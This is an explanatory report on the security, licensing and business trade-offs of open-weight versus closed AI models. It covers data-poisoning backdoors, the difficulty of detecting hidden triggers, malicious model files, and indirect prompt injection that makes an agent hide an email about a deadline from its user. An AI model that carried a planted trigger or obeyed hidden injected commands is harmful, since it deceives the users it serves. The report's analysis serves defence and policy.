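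The critics' own evidence suggests that lacking access to Mythos Preview was a modest disadvantage. If cheap public models find nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview, as AISLE argues, then a company could use them to find most of the flaws in its software. For example, customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Outsiders mainly lost the ability to test quickly which flaws were dangerous, so their staff had to spend more time sorting reports. That loss matters most to volunteers and small firms with little time to spare. All members also depended on continued permission to use Anthropic's models, and in June a US government order temporarily cut off access to the newest ones.

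Admitting more defenders would reduce these drawbacks but make leaks more likely. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one incident that year is about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. The real figures are unknown, and Anthropic can demand better security from new members, as it said in June that it would. But a programme large enough to reach most defenders would almost certainly let in some attackers, so its members would need to make good use of the time before that happened.

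## Is it riskier to run an open model or to rent a closed one?

One argument against downloading a model is that someone may have built or altered it to act against its users. American officials make this argument most often about Chinese models, but many organisations still adopt open-weight models for reasons of cost, privacy and control. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, adds that many of these organisations aren't dealing with the risks.

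Part of the worry about China is that people who use a Chinese company's own app send that company whatever they type. This doesn't happen when someone downloads the weights and runs them privately, because the weights are a file of numbers that can't send data on their own. A private copy can still leak data if its owner connects it to email or the internet.

### Hidden triggers

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that link a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, to unwanted behaviour. A poisoned medical model might summarise records correctly until the phrase appears, then leave out the patient's allergies.

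Someone outside the company that makes a model could plant a backdoor in it by putting poisoned text online. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean text was also in the training data. Companies train both open and closed models on text from the internet, so both kinds could pick up a backdoor this way.

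Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on these lists alone, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. But when they mixed in 100,000 lists that the unaltered model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

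In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appeared with the task of continuing numbers. Training could link German to the name or to the task, and linking it to the task took a smaller adjustment. No effect appeared in the tests because ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers. The clean lists had the same task without Michael or the German influence, so the name became the better explanation for the German.

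Clarke and colleagues summarise this in a simple formula for L, the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when someone uses the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With P = 5,000 and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. Similarly, replacing the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect in the experiment.

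In another test, the poisoned examples showed more worrying behaviour: an assistant cheating on small tasks after being told that only passing the grading script mattered. After training on 970 such examples, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given that instruction. When only a fifth of the 970 examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

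A company that buys training data and tests it separately could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful once mixed with the company's own data. The experiments don't show that a hospital would activate a dormant backdoor by training a downloaded model on its own records, because they combined the poisoned and clean examples in one training run. The language models were also small (4 and 8 billion parameters), and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

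### Why inspection may miss one

A user who has a model's weights can inspect and test it for as long as necessary. But nobody can read weights like source code, and tests may miss a backdoor if they don't include its trigger.

If the trigger is a phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 common words, a tester running 1,000 prompts a second could try all 2.5 billion two-word phrases in 29 days. Trying every three-word phrase would take about 4,000 years. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour, which may appear only in certain tasks.

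Testers can do better than guess at random if instructions that resemble the trigger also set off the backdoor. In the cheating experiment, one such instruction produced harmful answers 9.5% of the time. In the test with names, though, other names produced no German.

A suspicious pattern in a model's code also doesn't prove sabotage. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, but 27% when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than a deliberate backdoor.

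The American government's testers at CAISI did not report searching for planted triggers in their July assessment of GLM-5.2, so the assessment doesn't help settle the suspicion about Chinese models. Customers of a closed model have even less evidence, because they can test its answers but have to trust the provider to have examined the weights.

### Files that attack the computer

A model file can also directly compromise the computer, because some older formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run malicious code this way, though researchers had probably uploaded some of them as demonstrations.

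This danger is easier to deal with than a hidden trigger. Newer formats, such as safetensors, store only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. A user can also compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher lists, which shows whether anyone has changed the copy but not whether the original was safe.

The operator also has to secure the program that runs the model. Ollama is a popular free one, and the security vendor F5 warns that many people have left Ollama servers open to the internet. Even if the model's weights have no fault, strangers can use these servers to send spam, copy the model, or extract private information from documents connected to it.

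### Text that hijacks an agent

In agent hijacking, attackers hide commands in material that an AI agent will read, such as emails. The agent reads this material and its user's instructions as one stream of text, so it can mistake part of an email for an instruction. The attack doesn't require a faulty model file or a planted trigger.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. A user asks an agent to check for urgent messages. Text hidden in a marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

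Dziemian and colleagues held a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most cases, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. It was 4.8% against Kimi K2, an open model.

Open models were more vulnerable to attack as a group, but some closed models were no better. When the researchers repeated 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, 53% worked on the open Qwen3 VL, compared with 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% on Opus 4.5, which are both closed. The attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their text, which real attackers rarely can, so real success rates are probably lower.

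Chinese open models seem to have improved. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model in September 2025 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. In the July 2026 assessment, CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose the most effective for each model and task, and tested it on new cases, where none succeeded against GLM-5.2.

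CAISI then used an automated system that kept revising its attacks to suit each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more revisions than the other open models but fewer than the American closed ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the text. The closed models also had their providers' extra safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, so the test compared what a customer would get rather than the models alone.

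Renting a good closed model therefore probably reduces the risk of hijacking but doesn't remove it. F5 describes an attack on OpenAI's Deep Research agent, disclosed in January 2026, in which malicious text got into the agent's long-term memory and kept working in later sessions. With either kind of model, the owner can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do.

### What a customer gives up by renting

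A company that rents a closed model sends its data to the provider. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic admitted that this requirement hurt it with customers.

The provider can also change the model while customers depend on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Someone running downloaded weights can keep the old version as long as it is useful, but has to notice when it needs replacing.

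Customers can also lose access altogether. Anthropic's customers did on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected security partners. Both products used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards.

### The June outage

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter and reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties.

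The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

Lutnick didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. He cited two legal powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies one as covering temporary controls on emerging technology and the other as covering items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's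 chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

Anthropic gives the more specific explanation in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick to provide the technical evidence and to say whether unrestricted models had the same ability.

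On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He withdrew the order on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, after an outage of about 18 days. Fable came back with an extra filter that Anthropic said would block harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The order may have exceeded Lutnick's powers. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had not previously treated remote use of software as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone send questions to a model counts as releasing its technology. But a customer can't wait for a court to settle that. Legion LegalTech, which sells AI tools to lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company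 said Fable was "integral to building and operating its platform".

Switching to another American provider might not have removed the risk. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't cooperate before release. Someone with downloaded weights could have kept working through an order like this one. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released four days into the outage, got a lot of attention partly for that reason. But customers who could switch to an older Claude model or to GPT-5.5 lost only some quality, so the outage is a stronger argument for having a backup than for running every model privately.

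### A hospital chooses

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read incoming referrals, summarise patient records and draft 400 letters a day. It can rent a closed model or run an open one on its own machines.

| Risk | Rented closed model | Open model on the hospital's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of patient data | The vendor protects the data it receives; the hospital chooses what to send | The hospital protects everything |
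| Hidden trigger | The vendor has to look for it | The hospital can look for it but may not find it |
| Malicious model file | The vendor handles the files | The hospital checks the source, format and fingerprint |
| Hijacking | The vendor improves resistance; the hospital limits what the agent can do | The hospital limits the agent and adds any filters |
| Changes to the model | The vendor decides when | The hospital decides, and tests each replacement |
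| Loss of service | The vendor, or a government order, can end access | The hospital's own equipment or staff can fail |

A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines keeps patient records away from an outside AI company, but this helps only if it secures those machines. A hospital that takes months to install routine updates may put the records at more risk by keeping them than by paying a competent vendor to protect them. If it uses a vendor, it usually remains legally responsible for the records.

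Suppose 20 messages that try to hijack the agent reach it each year. At the competition's success rates, the chance that at least one works is about 10% with Opus 4.5 (1 − 0.995²⁰) and 63% with Kimi K2 (1 − 0.952²⁰). If the hospital doesn't let the agent send messages or change records, a successful attack can still spoil a summary but can't send the records to a stranger. A system that only drafts letters loses little from this restriction, because staff can check and send the letters themselves.

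The effect of an outage is easier to estimate. If the model saves five minutes per letter and the hospital writes 400 letters a day, losing it for 18 days adds 600 hours of staff time. A backup that saves four minutes per letter reduces that to 120 hours. A hospital that runs its own model without a backup loses about 67 hours if its server is down for two days.

A small hospital without security staff should probably rent, remove names and other identifying details from the records it sends where it can, and arrange a second supplier. A large hospital with a capable technical team has a good case for running an open model itself. It could also rent an open model from a specialist host. Its records would still go to an outside company, but if the host closed or raised its prices, the hospital could move the same model to another host or to its own machines.

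## What licence terms and business interests lie behind the positions?

A hospital that runs an open model can legally move it from one host to another only if its licence lets both hosts use it. A licence is a copyright owner's permission to copy, change or share a work, usually on conditions. The owner can sue people who break the conditions, but the licence doesn't change the file, which runs whether or not the user follows the terms.

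A company's licence terms are a clue to what it wants to protect, which may differ from what it says in public. Companies on every side of the dispute over the open release of AI talk about security, and most would also earn more if their side won.

### What a licence can do

The MIT licence, which Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2, lets people do almost anything with the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. A competitor may even sell a closed product built from it.

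Discourse has used version 2 of the GPL since it first published its code. Anyone who distributes a changed copy of Discourse must offer the changed source code on the same terms. A company that only runs its changed copy on a server isn't distributing it, so it can keep the changes private. A variant called the AGPL requires such a company to offer the changed code to people who use the program over a network. Cal.com used the AGPL before it closed its code.

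Some licences forbid harmful uses. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who shares the model to pass the list on. Source-available licences often forbid a commercial use instead, such as selling the program as a competing service.

| Terms | Example | Main condition | Who can enforce them | Open-source licence? |
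|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | GLM-5.2 | Keep the copyright notice | Z.ai | Yes |
| GPL | Discourse | Share the source of any version you distribute | Discourse, and contributors who kept their copyright | Yes |
| Llama licence | Llama 4 | Follow Meta's use policy; the largest companies need permission | Meta, in the courts of California | No |
| Ban on harmful uses | BLOOM | Avoid the listed uses and pass the list on | The model's developers | No |
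| Source-available | HashiCorp's Terraform | Don't sell a competing service | HashiCorp | No |

To enforce a licence, the owner has to notice the breach, identify the user and pay for a lawsuit. A fraudster who uses GLM-5.2 to write phishing emails doesn't breach its licence, because the MIT terms don't prohibit it. If they did, the breach would be less serious than the fraudster's other offences. Meta can end a user's right to Llama and require the user to delete it, but it can't see whether a private copy is still running.

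It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, because a training program, not a person, produces the numbers. If it doesn't, a developer may have to rely on the contract that users accept when they download the model. Someone who got a copy elsewhere may never have accepted that contract.

Licences work best against companies with a public product, a legal department and money to lose. These companies are seldom the attackers people worry about, but they are often the licensor's competitors.

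### Meta's terms for Llama

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) combines commercial terms with rules about harm. A company needs Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Because Meta counts users only for that month, the rule applies to a few companies that were already very large and not to a start-up that grows later. A company with a billion users is no more likely than a small one to help a criminal, so this rule can hardly be about security. Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* describes the same rule in the Llama 2 licence as an anti-competitive measure against Meta's most significant rivals.

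Meta used to forbid using Llama or its answers to improve any other large language model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) compares the licences before and after Meta changed this rule in July 2024. The Llama 4 terms let people train other models on Llama's answers, but the name of any such model they release must begin with "Llama". Meta also signed the July 2026 letter, which defends distillation as a widely used technique and part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. Meta's own licence had banned much of that technique while Llama was one of the leading open models.

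Nobel and colleagues compared the Llama 3.2 licence with the Open Source Definition. The 700-million-user rule conflicts with the condition against discriminating between people or groups, and the list of forbidden uses conflicts with the condition against excluding fields of activity. The terms also change when someone builds Llama into a product, which conflicts with the condition that licences be technology-neutral. Meta could fix most of these conflicts by editing the licence. The definition also requires source code in the form that programmers would prefer to modify, and this is harder to fix because Meta doesn't publish Llama's training data.

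The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* makes similar criticisms and accuses Meta of "open washing", or claiming the reputation of openness without granting its freedoms. A post on the Initiative's forum quotes another restriction, which denies rights to Llama 4's multimodal models to people living in the European Union and companies based there.

Open-source licences can't ban even obviously bad uses. According to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*, the Open Source Initiative's reason is that nobody can know beforehand what good or bad will come of a use. Meta's policy for Llama 2, for example, restricted work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure. Drug dealers would ignore such a policy, but it might lead a cautious hospital lawyer to tell the pharmacy not to use the model for managing morphine.

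### When is an AI model open source?

The Open Source Definition was written for programs, which other programmers can rebuild with little more than the source code. Rebuilding an AI model also requires the training data, or something very like it. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition. According to The Verge Today (2024), it requires developers to provide the complete code for building and running the system, the settings and weights from training, and enough detail about the data for others to understand and re-create it.

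GLM-5.2's MIT licence is not enough to make the model open-source AI. The licence lets people use what Z.ai has published, but it doesn't oblige Z.ai to publish anything more.

Some free-software advocates thought the new definition too weak because it requires only a description of the data, not the data itself. Nobody can fully study or rebuild a model from a description. The definition's supporters replied that a hospital can't lawfully publish the patient records behind a medical model, and that a stricter rule would exclude nearly every useful system. Meta objected that no single definition could cover such complicated and fast-changing systems. It also had a commercial reason to object, since Llama didn't qualify.

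The missing data matters to the security argument because the signatories of the July letter expect open models to benefit from outside scrutiny as open-source software has. Nobel and colleagues explain that people who disagree with an open-source project's owners can fork it, meaning they take the code and develop it in a new direction. Apple built the core of its Mac operating system partly from code that others had published. By contrast, someone with only Llama's weights can adjust the model but can't retrain it from scratch without what Meta has kept. Nobel and colleagues compare this to trying to work out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake.

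Some developers keep their training data secret to reduce the risk of copyright lawsuits, not to guard against attackers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out in *Unbundling AI Openness* that training data almost always includes copyrighted work, so documenting it makes it easier for copyright owners to sue. A large company can afford to lose such a case, but a small open project might not survive the loss.

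Openwashing can benefit companies because customers trust the word "open" and some laws give open models advantages. The European Union's AI Act relaxes certain duties for developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and information about use, even if they don't publish the training data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat misleading claims of openness as a deceptive business practice, using the Open Source AI Definition as a benchmark. Experts disagree about that definition, which would make this approach less effective.

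### Who earns from what

Chip makers have a financial reason to favour open models, because lower prices can lead customers to run more tasks. Suppose a company pays $10 for a task on a closed model, with $4 going to the use of chips and $6 to the model's developer. An open model does the same task for $5, with $4 going to chips and $1 to the host. If the lower price leads customers to run twice as many tasks, spending on chips doubles. The closed model's developer loses $6 in revenue for each task that customers move to the open model.

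*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes a familiar strategy in which a company sells more of its own product by making the products used with it cheaper. Nvidia can sell more chips if AI models are cheap, but only up to a point, because closed developers are among its largest customers and would buy fewer chips if their income collapsed.

| Who | Main income | What they gain from openness | What they gain from closure or restrictions |
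|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Hardware | More companies run models and need chips | Rich closed developers keep buying chips for training |
| Cloud firms, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Renting computers and hosting models | Models to host without paying a developer for each use | Sales of closed models, and the value of stakes in their developers |
| Closed labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to their models | Outside research they can use | Fewer cheap substitutes |
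| Open labs, such as Z.ai and Moonshot | Hosted access and services | Users, reputation and trust abroad | More income per user if they close later models |
| Security vendors, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks | Protection against attacks | Models to build into products, and worried customers | Early access to models that others lack |
| Firms that host their own code, such as Discourse and Cal.com | Subscriptions | Free publicity and outside help | Competitors can't copy the code |

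Open labs have commercial reasons too. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites an interview in which Zixuan Li of Z.ai said that companies like his publish weights partly to build acceptance overseas. Li thought it "necessary to be open right now" for people to use Z.ai's models. "Right now" suggests that Z.ai might close later models once people trust the company. Stout doubts that a lab could give models away to ruin its competitors and then raise prices. People would keep the old weights, as he says, but customers who want a better model might still have to pay for the next one.

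Shepard reported Nvidia's clear interest in the July letter on the day the letter came out. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Cornell University computer scientist Artzi (2026) suggests that Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because it would like AI work spread over many customers, none of them strong enough to design its own chips. He admits that academics like him also depend on open models for research, and he discloses that Google DeepMind employs him.

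The letter asks the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, which would bring more business to chip makers and cloud firms. It does not commit signatories to publish anything. Google and OpenAI signed it but still keep their best models closed, and Nvidia keeps most of CUDA, the software programmers use to run work on its chips, closed as well. That same month, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that open-weight models discourage investment in better ones. State of AI describes two signatories, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, as nonprofits with no commercial stake, though the Linux Foundation gets much of its money from member companies, including several that signed.

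Anthropic has as much at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that investors valued it at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That valuation assumes customers will keep paying high prices for access to its models. All three measures that Anthropic supports would help it. Controls on chip exports hold back its Chinese competitors, at Nvidia's expense. A crackdown on distillation protects its product from copying. Mandatory safety testing would apply to its own models too, but the tests would probably be harder for open developers to pass, because a closed developer can add filters on its servers while an open developer has to make the weights themselves safe. That difference is fair if open release really is more dangerous, but it still benefits Anthropic.

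Amodei also rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese models, although he wrote that it "would protect US AI companies from competition", which would include Anthropic. His reason was that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Uren repeats a claim by an Axios source close to the Trump administration that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The source is anonymous and didn't name the labs, so the claim doesn't disprove Amodei's denial.

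Some companies also have interests on both sides. Eight of the eleven outside partners that Anthropic named when it launched Project Glasswing later signed the open-weights letter, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Nvidia. They benefited from early access to a restricted model and also wanted open ones. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) notes that Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, signed too.

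### Microsoft in 2002

According to Shepard, Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind the July 2026 letter. A generation earlier, Microsoft had been the best-known opponent of open source. In May 2002, a federal court was considering remedies for Microsoft's abuse of its monopoly, and nine American states wanted the company to disclose more technical information so that competitors' programs could work with Windows. Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, testified that such disclosures could harm national security. He also conceded under questioning that some Microsoft code had flaws too serious to disclose safely.

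The following month the Alexis de Tocqueville Institution, an American think tank, warned that terrorists might find government networks easier to attack if the government switched to open-source software. Microsoft confirmed that it gave the institution money but did not confirm that it had paid for the warning.

The Defense Department had asked MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, how much open-source software the department used. In its final report, in January 2003, MITRE counted 115 such programs and warned that banning them would damage the department's ability to defend its networks. The same month, Microsoft began a programme that let governments inspect the Windows source code under confidentiality terms. Russia joined at once and China soon after.

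Microsoft showed its code under contract to the governments of Russia and China, which were considering Linux and to which it was selling Windows. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that disclosure would endanger American national security, although Microsoft could say that showing code to governments under contract is different from showing it to everyone. Allchin's concession still has some weight, because a company seldom embarrasses itself in court without a reason. Microsoft probably did have dangerous flaws to hide, but it also had a strong commercial interest in hiding the rest of its code.

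### OpenAI's emails and its GPT-4 report

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote to Elon Musk and the other founders about an essay that questioned this openness. Sutskever worried that if AI suddenly improved very fast, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to powerful AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Until then, he thought sharing was the right strategy for recruiting staff. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

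OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its mission. The email shows that OpenAI's openness was partly a way to recruit researchers, who like to publish, because it couldn't match Google's salaries. People often cite the email as proof that the openness was insincere, but it also shows that Sutskever held the safety argument for closure almost seven years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no product to protect.

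By March 2023, OpenAI had a very valuable product. It withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training method and data from the model's technical report, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but that this would change.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best. Nobel and colleagues recall that within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI might have been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. Models had become more capable since 2023, so the general danger had presumably grown, but the competition had also changed. OpenAI tested gpt-oss unusually thoroughly for misuse before releasing it, so security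 and competition again both played a part.

### Meta closes and reopens

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that open models would be safer than closed ones. He said publishing Llama didn't hurt Meta's income because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced.

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Fortune (2026) reports that outside programmers could use it only through a private preview for selected partners, which made it more closed than the products of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Armbruster, who cites Axios, Meta planned to release closed versions first for "safety and competitive reasons" and open ones later. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) partly supports the safety reason. It judges the risks acceptable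 for release inside Meta's own assistant, partly because of safeguards around the model, and a downloaded copy would lack those safeguards.

In July Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, the first model it had charged businesses to use, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also reports that Zuckerberg put the price at about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charge for comparable models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can afford this because advertising can pay for its models, while other labs depend on subscriptions and sales of access. Selling access to models was now part of Meta's business, so Zuckerberg's explanation from 2024 no longer held.

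Meta then returned to open release. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a family of small models, with an essay by Zuckerberg in favour of American open-source AI. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of its competitors', and to reassure investors. In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open.

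Meta released the two models under different licences. Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model*. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that its licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers can use it for free. This stricter licence protects Meta's income but does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because a criminal can download either model. Meta addressed misuse separately by giving the larger model extra safety training.

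### Companies that gave commercial reasons

Several software companies have restricted their code without mentioning attackers. Elastic, which makes a popular search program, dropped its open-source licence in January 2021 because Amazon was selling the program as a hosted service. HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing servers, did the same in August 2023, as did the database company Redis in March 2024. Sacra's *Cal.com adopts restrictive licensing model* compares Cal.com with all three.

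Their customers and competitors responded to the new terms by developing their own versions of the programs. Amazon forked Elastic's program. Trend Reader (2026) recounts that programmers forked HashiCorp's Terraform within weeks, under the name OpenTofu. Elastic and Redis have since offered their programs under the AGPL as well, so people can again get them under an open-source licence. Elastic, Redis and Amazon all signed the July letter.

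All three companies had kept their code readable. Their problem was a competitor selling their work, which a licence can solve because the competitor is a known company that can be sued. A company worried about attackers has to hide its code. Whether a company changes its licence or hides its code is therefore some evidence of what it fears.

### Why did Cal.com close its code?

Cal.com's decision to hide its code fits the security reason that Pumfleet gave. AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source* says that the commercial edition was previously source-available, so Cal.com already had legal protection against competitors that wanted to sell that edition. WhyOps adds that in January 2026 a security firm published serious flaws in Cal.com's service, including one that let attackers take over accounts, which might well have frightened the company.

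Discourse nevertheless called security "a convenient frame" for decisions about something else. It suggested three other pressures to close code. A well-funded competitor can copy an open product and sell it at half the price. Users of an open project complain publicly about decisions they dislike, and closing the code ends the argument. Investors ask why the company gives away what they have just paid for. Discourse added that it didn't think Cal.com was acting in bad faith.

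The features that Cal.com left out of Cal.diy fit this explanation. Williams, in *Moving to closed-source*, gives the company's own list. Besides the team features, single sign-on, workflows and analytics, Cal.com removed:

- forms that direct visitors to the right member of staff
- instant bookings and AI phone calls
- logs that record who changed a booking
- administrators' ability to act as another user
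- the tools for billing and compliance documents

What Cal.com withheld from its public version is mostly what large organisations pay for. Sacra's *Cal.com* estimates that the company's recurring revenue reached $10 million a year in July 2026 and that about 60% of it came from enterprise contracts. Cal.com left the connections to users' calendars in the public version. These give access to people's private appointments, so they would have been an obvious choice to withhold if the company had been choosing by value to attackers.

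But the list is better evidence of how Cal.com divided its product than of why it closed the code. The live versions of the shared parts, including the rewritten login system, are private too. And any company that publishes a free edition would keep back the features it earns money from, even if it really did fear attackers.

Cal.com had earlier planned to open its enterprise features, including single sign-on. Pumfleet announced the plan in a post that also recommended the AGPL for software that runs over a network. Under the AGPL, a competitor that offered a modified Cal.com online had to share its changes. Cal.diy's MIT licence has no such rule, which helps competitors but also lets Cal.com put volunteers' improvements into its closed product without publishing the result. Former interns now maintain Cal.diy, while the company's engineers work on the commercial version.

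AI may also have given Cal.com a commercial reason to hide its code. Copyright protects a program's text but not its ideas, and a competitor with an AI coding tool can, with little effort, write a new program that does the same things. Puac, in *Changelog*, attributes the change to "the rise of AI and industry-wide impact to open source", which is broader than the "one simple reason" in Pumfleet's announcement. It's FOSS asked whether AI was the cause or "the perfect scapegoat". It could easily have been both, if AI worried the engineers about security and the people who set the prices about competition.

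Discourse also has a business interest, since it competes for customers partly by being open, and Cal.com's announcement gave it an opportunity to advertise. Anyone can look up its 50 security fixes, so this interest is no reason to dismiss them.

### Why an interest doesn't refute an argument

Nvidia and Anthropic both had a financial interest in the July dispute, where Nvidia defended open models as safe and Anthropic warned that they were dangerous. Those interests don't refute either company's argument, because if they did, both of these opposing positions would be false. A financial interest is a reason to doubt someone's word, and it matters most when there is no other evidence for the claim.

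Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is too dangerous to publish. A developer with nothing to gain from keeping it closed would warn of the danger 90% of the time if the model was dangerous and 10% of the time if it wasn't, so its warning raises the chance of danger to 90%. A developer that profits from closure might warn just as often if the model was dangerous, but 60% of the time if it wasn't. Its warning raises the chance only to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5). That warning is still evidence of danger, but much weaker evidence than a test that a stranger can repeat.

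A company's statement deserves more trust when it goes against the company's interest. Z.ai had a commercial reason to describe GLM-5.3 as harmless, but it warned that the model was very good at exploiting flaws. Artzi, who is scornful of nearly everyone's motives, still accepts that the security reasons for closed models are "not invalid".

Outsiders can't know a company's motives, but they can compare what it does with what its stated reason would require, and ask when the restriction ends. Z.ai named a date for GLM-5.3's weights. Cal.com says that it is closed "for now" and hopes to reopen "one day", without saying what would have to change. But a time limit doesn't prove that the motive is security. HashiCorp's commercial licence turns into an open-source one after four years, because by then the old version is little use to a competitor. A company with a security reason should be able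 to name a condition for reopening, such as several AI scanners in a row finding no serious new flaws.

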